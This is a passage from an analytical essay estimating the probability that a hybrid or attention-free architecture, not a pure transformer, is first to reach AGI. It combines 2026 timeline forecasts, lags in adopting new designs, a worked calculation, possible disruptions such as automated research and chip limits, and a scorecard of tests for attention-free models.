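Llion Jones, who also co-wrote the 2017 paper, thinks the field is stuck in a "local minimum", a design that is better than its near neighbors but not the best available. In genfutures' *The Post-Transformer Era*, he says that because the models work so well, it is "too easy for people to sweep these problems under the carpet". His argument is about how researchers spend their time, so it could be correct even if transformers reach AGI first, because alternatives don't improve unless researchers work on them.

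In May 2026 Jones debated the transformer's future with Mathias Lechner of Liquid AI, Adrian Kosowski of Pathway and Łukasz Kaiser, who also co-wrote the paper. All four have a stake in the answer. Jones, Lechner and Kosowski helped found companies that look for alternatives to transformers, and Kaiser, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, has invested in Pathway.

The models their companies build are more informative than anyone's position in a debate. Liquid AI's LFM2 family mixes attention layers with short convolutions that cover only three tokens, so it would count as attention only under the three-way wording. Pathway's model is a real alternative, but nobody has shown it working at a useful size.

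A sensible next step would be to train a 7-billion-parameter Dragon Hatchling or Titans model on the same data as Olmo 3 and Olmo Hybrid. Outside researchers could then give the new model and both Olmo models the same months-long stream of work. The training run would take about as much compute as Olmo Hybrid's, which a large company that believed in the design could easily provide.

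## How to put a probability on the outcome

The longer AGI takes, the more time a rival has to overtake transformers, so a forecast about architecture needs a forecast about dates. The simplest way to combine them is to split the future into periods. For each period, the forecaster multiplies the probability that AGI arrives then by the probability that it is a rival design if it does, and adds up the results:

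```
P(rival is first) = sum over all periods of
    P(AGI arrives in the period) x P(it is a rival | it arrives in the period)
```

The second factor must be conditional on the arrival date. If AGI arrives in 2027, it will almost certainly use a design that labs already train at full scale. If it takes until 2045, today's models probably lacked something, which makes a different design more likely. The probabilities of the periods must add up to 100%, so the result assumes that AGI arrives eventually.

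### When AGI might arrive

Forecasts made in 2026 differ by decades, partly because forecasters define AGI differently. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, a November post by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), gives some of the earliest dates. It comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of AI experts and successful forecasters, gives much later dates. The evaluation group METR published a simple model in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). The investor Nathan Benaich's annual *State of AI Report* also includes a prediction, which Lee (2026) criticizes in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* for having no definition.

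| Forecast | What has to happen | When |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35 to 65% before 2028 |
| State of AI Report, October 2026 | "AGI", undefined | 2027 |
| METR, February 2026 | AI automates 99% of AI research and development | about 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, April and May 2026 | in every mainly non-physical occupation, a commercial system outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
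| Metaculus, 2025 | one system passes a long Turing test, builds a model car, and passes exam and programming tests | median mid-2030 |

The experts in the survey also gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 if it comes before 2100. Multiplying by the 80% chance they gave that it will come before 2100 yields about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. Their definition is demanding because it includes a cost limit and covers every office occupation, and they were asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists. So the gap of more than 20 years between their forecast and the AI Futures Project's isn't all due to disagreement about how fast AI is improving.

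The survey is also out of date. It closed in May, before most of this year's results in mathematics, and forecasters like these have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, were among those who underestimated it most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of more than 1,000 expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of these, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. But most forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment and GDP so far. Because the institute's definition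 of AGI is about jobs, the forecasters' errors on benchmarks are only a partial reason to make its date earlier.

The AI Futures Project's dates are hardly more stable. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). An automated coder is an AI that a leading lab would keep even if it had to fire all its human software engineers. In August, the group's most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7-fold by November. Lifland and colleagues then calculated from a METR report that AI was already speeding up progress that much at Anthropic. They now expect an AI that could replace all of a lab's human researchers to arrive in 2027.

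METR had pointed out that changing one setting in the group's model could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. The group has since added two other methods, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue, and all three give similar dates. Even so, Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project put the chance of the automated coder arriving at only 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035.

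80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, concludes that every group has shortened its estimates and that none seems especially reliable. A forecaster should therefore run the calculation with at least one fast and one slow timeline.

### How long a new design takes to reach a flagship model

The transformer appeared in 2017 and GPT-3 in 2020, a lag of three years. Linear attention became widely known in 2020 and was used in Kimi K3 in 2026, a lag of six years. The average is 4.5 years, but two cases are too few to estimate the true average precisely. If lags follow an exponential distribution, in which the chance of adoption is the same every year, the 95% confidence interval for the true average runs from 1.6 to 37 years.

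The lags also depend on which models count as flagships. The transformer's is only one year if the first GPT counts, and linear attention's is five if MiniMax M1 does. Kimi Delta Attention went from Kimi Linear to K3 in nine months, which is a better guide to how fast a lab can adopt a new recurrent layer once it has the software for a similar one. K3 also trailed the best closed models, so linear attention may not have reached the top models yet.

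The base rate also leaves out designs that are still waiting. RWKV and Mamba both appeared in 2023, and neither has yet been the basis of a flagship model without attention. Adding about three years of waiting for each raises the estimated average lag:

```
(3 + 6 + 3 + 3) years / 2 adoptions = 7.5 years per adoption
```

At that rate, an existing attention-free design has a 23% chance of being used in a flagship model within two years. That model would then have to be the first to reach AGI. If the chance of that is one in eight, which is a guess, the probability for the next two years is about 3%.

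The lags are most useful for ruling out designs. With a lag of three to six years, a design that reaches AGI in 2028 would have been published between 2022 and 2025. A design that nobody has published yet is therefore a poor bet for 2028 but a reasonable one for 2035.

### A worked example

All the inputs in this example are illustrative. They imply a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2028, which is later than the AI Futures Project's forecast and much earlier than the expert survey's.

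| | AGI arrives | Attention-free, if so | Contribution | Hybrid or attention-free, if so | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| by the end of 2028 | 50% | 3% | 1.5% | 40% | 20% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 15% | 3.75% | 60% | 15% |
| after 2032 | 25% | 40% | 10% | 70% | 17.5% |
| total | 100% | | about 15% | | about 53% |

The probability that a rival architecture reaches AGI first is 15% if only attention-free models count as rivals, and 53% if hybrids count too. In the three-way wording proposed earlier, the probabilities are about 48% for attention-only models, 37% for hybrids and 15% for attention-free models.

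Changing the definition moves the answer by 37 points, and few pieces of evidence could move it that far. Doubling the attention-free model's chances in all three periods, which would take a major breakthrough, gives only 31%. A much slower timeline also has less effect than the definition:

| Timeline | Attention-free | Hybrid or attention-free |
|---|---|---|
| 50% by 2028, 25% in 2029 to 2032, 25% later | 15% | 53% |
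| 5% by 2028, 10% in 2029 to 2032, 85% later | 36% | 68% |

Two thirds of the 15% probability given to attention-free models comes from cases where AGI arrives after 2032, although AGI has only a one-in-four chance of arriving that late. Someone who is confident that AGI will arrive by 2028 can almost ignore attention-free models, but still has to decide whether hybrids count.

The 40% for the last period also includes designs that are neither transformers nor recurrent, because any design without full attention counts as attention-free under the three-way wording. If such designs account for a quarter of that 40%, the total for recurrent models alone falls by 2.5 points.

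### What could break the base rate

**Automated search.** AI systems that look for better designs could shorten the lag. Dubach describes several early experiments. In 2025, Google's AlphaEvolve, an agent that repeatedly rewrites and tests programs, made one of Gemini's kernels 23% faster and cut the model's training time by 1%. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy released AutoResearch, a 630-line script that lets an AI agent change training code, run a five-minute experiment, check the result and try again. Karpathy had already tuned his code for training a model to GPT-2's level, but the agent found about 20 more improvements that also worked on larger models. Together they cut the training time by 11%. Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, ran 37 experiments overnight and got a model with 0.8 billion parameters to outperform one with 1.6 billion.

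At the sixfold yearly progress used earlier, a 1% cut in training time equals two days of progress and an 11% cut equals 24 days. These are useful improvements to existing systems, but a successor to attention would have to offer much more. Five-minute experiments are also poorly suited to finding one. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, so a search that keeps whatever performs best in five minutes could discard a design that is better only in large models. The models' lack of originality in Epoch AI's November tests is another reason to doubt that they would find a successor.

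It is also unclear how much AI speeds up research. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI sped up coding about 4 times. A METR study measured a speedup of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part, according to the AI Futures Project. METR recently estimated that overall AI progress at Anthropic was about twice the historical rate, and it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times.

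If research ran 1.7 times as fast, a lag of three to six years would shrink to 1.8 to 3.5 years, but AGI would also arrive sooner. If both speed up equally, a rival's chance of being first stays the same. Automation helps rivals only if labs use it more for new architectures than for improving existing models, or if it removes an obstacle that mainly affects rivals, such as the lack of fast kernels. Automation would matter most if AI replaced human researchers in 2027 but AGI took several more years. A forecaster who expects that could raise the attention-free model's chance in 2029 to 2032 from 15% to 25%, which adds 2.5 percentage points to the total.

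The lags are measured from public papers to public models, so they leave out secret work. If a closed lab secretly put linear attention into its flagship model in 2024, the true lag was four years. Labs may also have invented designs that they never published, and outsiders would then learn of the invention and its use at the same time. Secrecy affects the forecast for hybrids most. If a leading lab disclosed that its flagship model was a hybrid, the 40% for the first period might rise to 70%, and the total would go from 53% to 68%. If the lab disclosed that the model used attention in every layer, the 40% might fall to 15% and the total to 40%.

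The AI Futures Project's forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, but one has started. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for labs to improve their models more slowly in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). According to *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026), Anthropic has since delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

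These measures would hardly change a forecast about architecture. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are this short because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If AGI is also delayed by 126 days, and its probability is spread evenly within each period, about 8 percentage points move from the first period to the second and 2 from the second to the third. This raises the attention-free total by 1.5 points and the total with hybrids by 2.

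A slowdown of several years would matter far more. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues for pausing AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement. If a pause left a 5% chance of AGI by 2028, 45% for 2029 to 2032 and 50% for later, the totals would be 27% and 64%. They could be higher if the agreement limited large training runs but allowed small experiments, since researchers would have years to test new designs. However, nobody could find out which designs worked at scale until the limits ended.

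**Limits on compute.** When chips are scarce, a lab has more reason to choose an efficient design. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), citing The Verge, reports that Nvidia has stopped sending AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia after the US tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using data centers abroad. These restrictions give Chinese labs another reason to build hybrids but also make them less likely to reach AGI first.

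The chip rules can therefore lower the chance that the first AGI is a hybrid. Suppose that a Chinese lab has a 10% chance of building AGI first and would use a hybrid 90% of the time, and that any other lab would use one 35% of the time. The chance that the first AGI is a hybrid is then 40.5%. If the rules halve the Chinese lab's chance of being first, the chance of a hybrid falls to about 38%. A chip shortage that also affected American labs would be better for recurrent models.

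### A scorecard for attention-free models

Hybrids have largely caught up with transformers in pretraining, although their results on hard reasoning after post-training are mixed. Attention-free models still have most of their catching up to do. The scorecard gives a threshold for each result they would need to show, and a judgment-based multiplier to apply to the 15% in the worked example if they meet it.

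| | Threshold | Status in December 2026 | Multiply odds by | New total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | within 2 points of a matched transformer at up to 128,000 tokens | almost 7 points behind at 4,096 tokens | 2 | 24% |
| State tracking | at least 5 points more unfamiliar agent tasks completed at equal cost, with both models free to reason | ahead only on toy tasks | 1.5 | 20% |
| Scaling | no higher loss than a transformer at 10^24 operations, including on repeated phrases | lower average loss up to about 10^23, but weak on repeated phrases | 2 | 24% |
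| Cost | half the cost per completed task of the best hybrid | hybrids already get most of the saving | 1.5 | 20% |
| Post-training | within 2 points of a transformer on hard mathematics and programming after the same reinforcement learning | no matched test at scale | 3 | 30% |
| New capability | passes a test that matched transformers and hybrids fail at two model sizes, even with tools and updated weights | none shown | 5 | 38% |

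The multipliers apply to the odds in each period. For example, a 40% chance is odds of 2 to 3. If an attention-free model passes the recall test, the odds double to 4 to 3, or 57%. The same doubling raises the 3% to about 6% and the 15% to 26%. Weighting the new chances by the probability of each period gives an overall chance of 24%.

Post-training has a larger multiplier than recall because today's leading models get much of their ability from it, and because only a model that is already good can pass the post-training test. A new capability has the largest multiplier because it would give labs a reason to switch architectures that a cheaper model does not. That multiplier applies only if hybrids lack the capability, since a lab that could get it from a hybrid would have no reason to give up attention.

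One strong model might pass several of these tests at once, so the results would be overlapping evidence. Applying all six multipliers to the odds would raise even the 3% probability of AGI by 2028 to 81%, which is far too high for a design that labs would still have to scale up. It is safer to apply the largest multiplier in full and then ask how surprising each further result is, given the ones already known.

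A failed test should also change the forecast. Suppose a lab trains a large attention-free model and the forecaster gives it a 20% chance of passing the recall test. If a pass would raise the total from 15% to 24%, a failure should lower it to about 13%. If a failure would lower it by less, the forecaster expects the total to rise on average and should raise it before the test.

### Common errors

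- **Extrapolating from small models.** The ranking of two designs can change with size, as it did in the Olmo study's small-model tests.

- **Mixing definitions.** A forecaster might take the date from the AI Futures Project, whose milestone covers office work, and the architecture from a market that requires a robot. The two systems could arrive years apart and use different designs.

- **Misjudging progress on low scores.** Todd admits to having overlooked that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can be as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Todd forecast 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, and AI reached 94% by September. An attention-free model that doubles a very low score may likewise be improving faster than it seems.

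- **Leaving old numbers in place.** The AI Futures Project changed its forecast substantially in less than three months. The chances for each architecture need the same attention, especially when a lab publishes weights or a technical report.

- **Asking an AI forecaster for the whole answer.** Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that such systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but lists conditional questions among the remaining challenges. The method here depends on conditional probabilities. There is also less evidence about how AI forecasters do on unusual events far in the future. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, two of them gave 1% and 2.2% for a treaty between the US and China to slow down AI, which differ by a factor of two. They should do better on a narrow question with a near date, such as whether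 Moonshot's next flagship model will still have recurrent layers.
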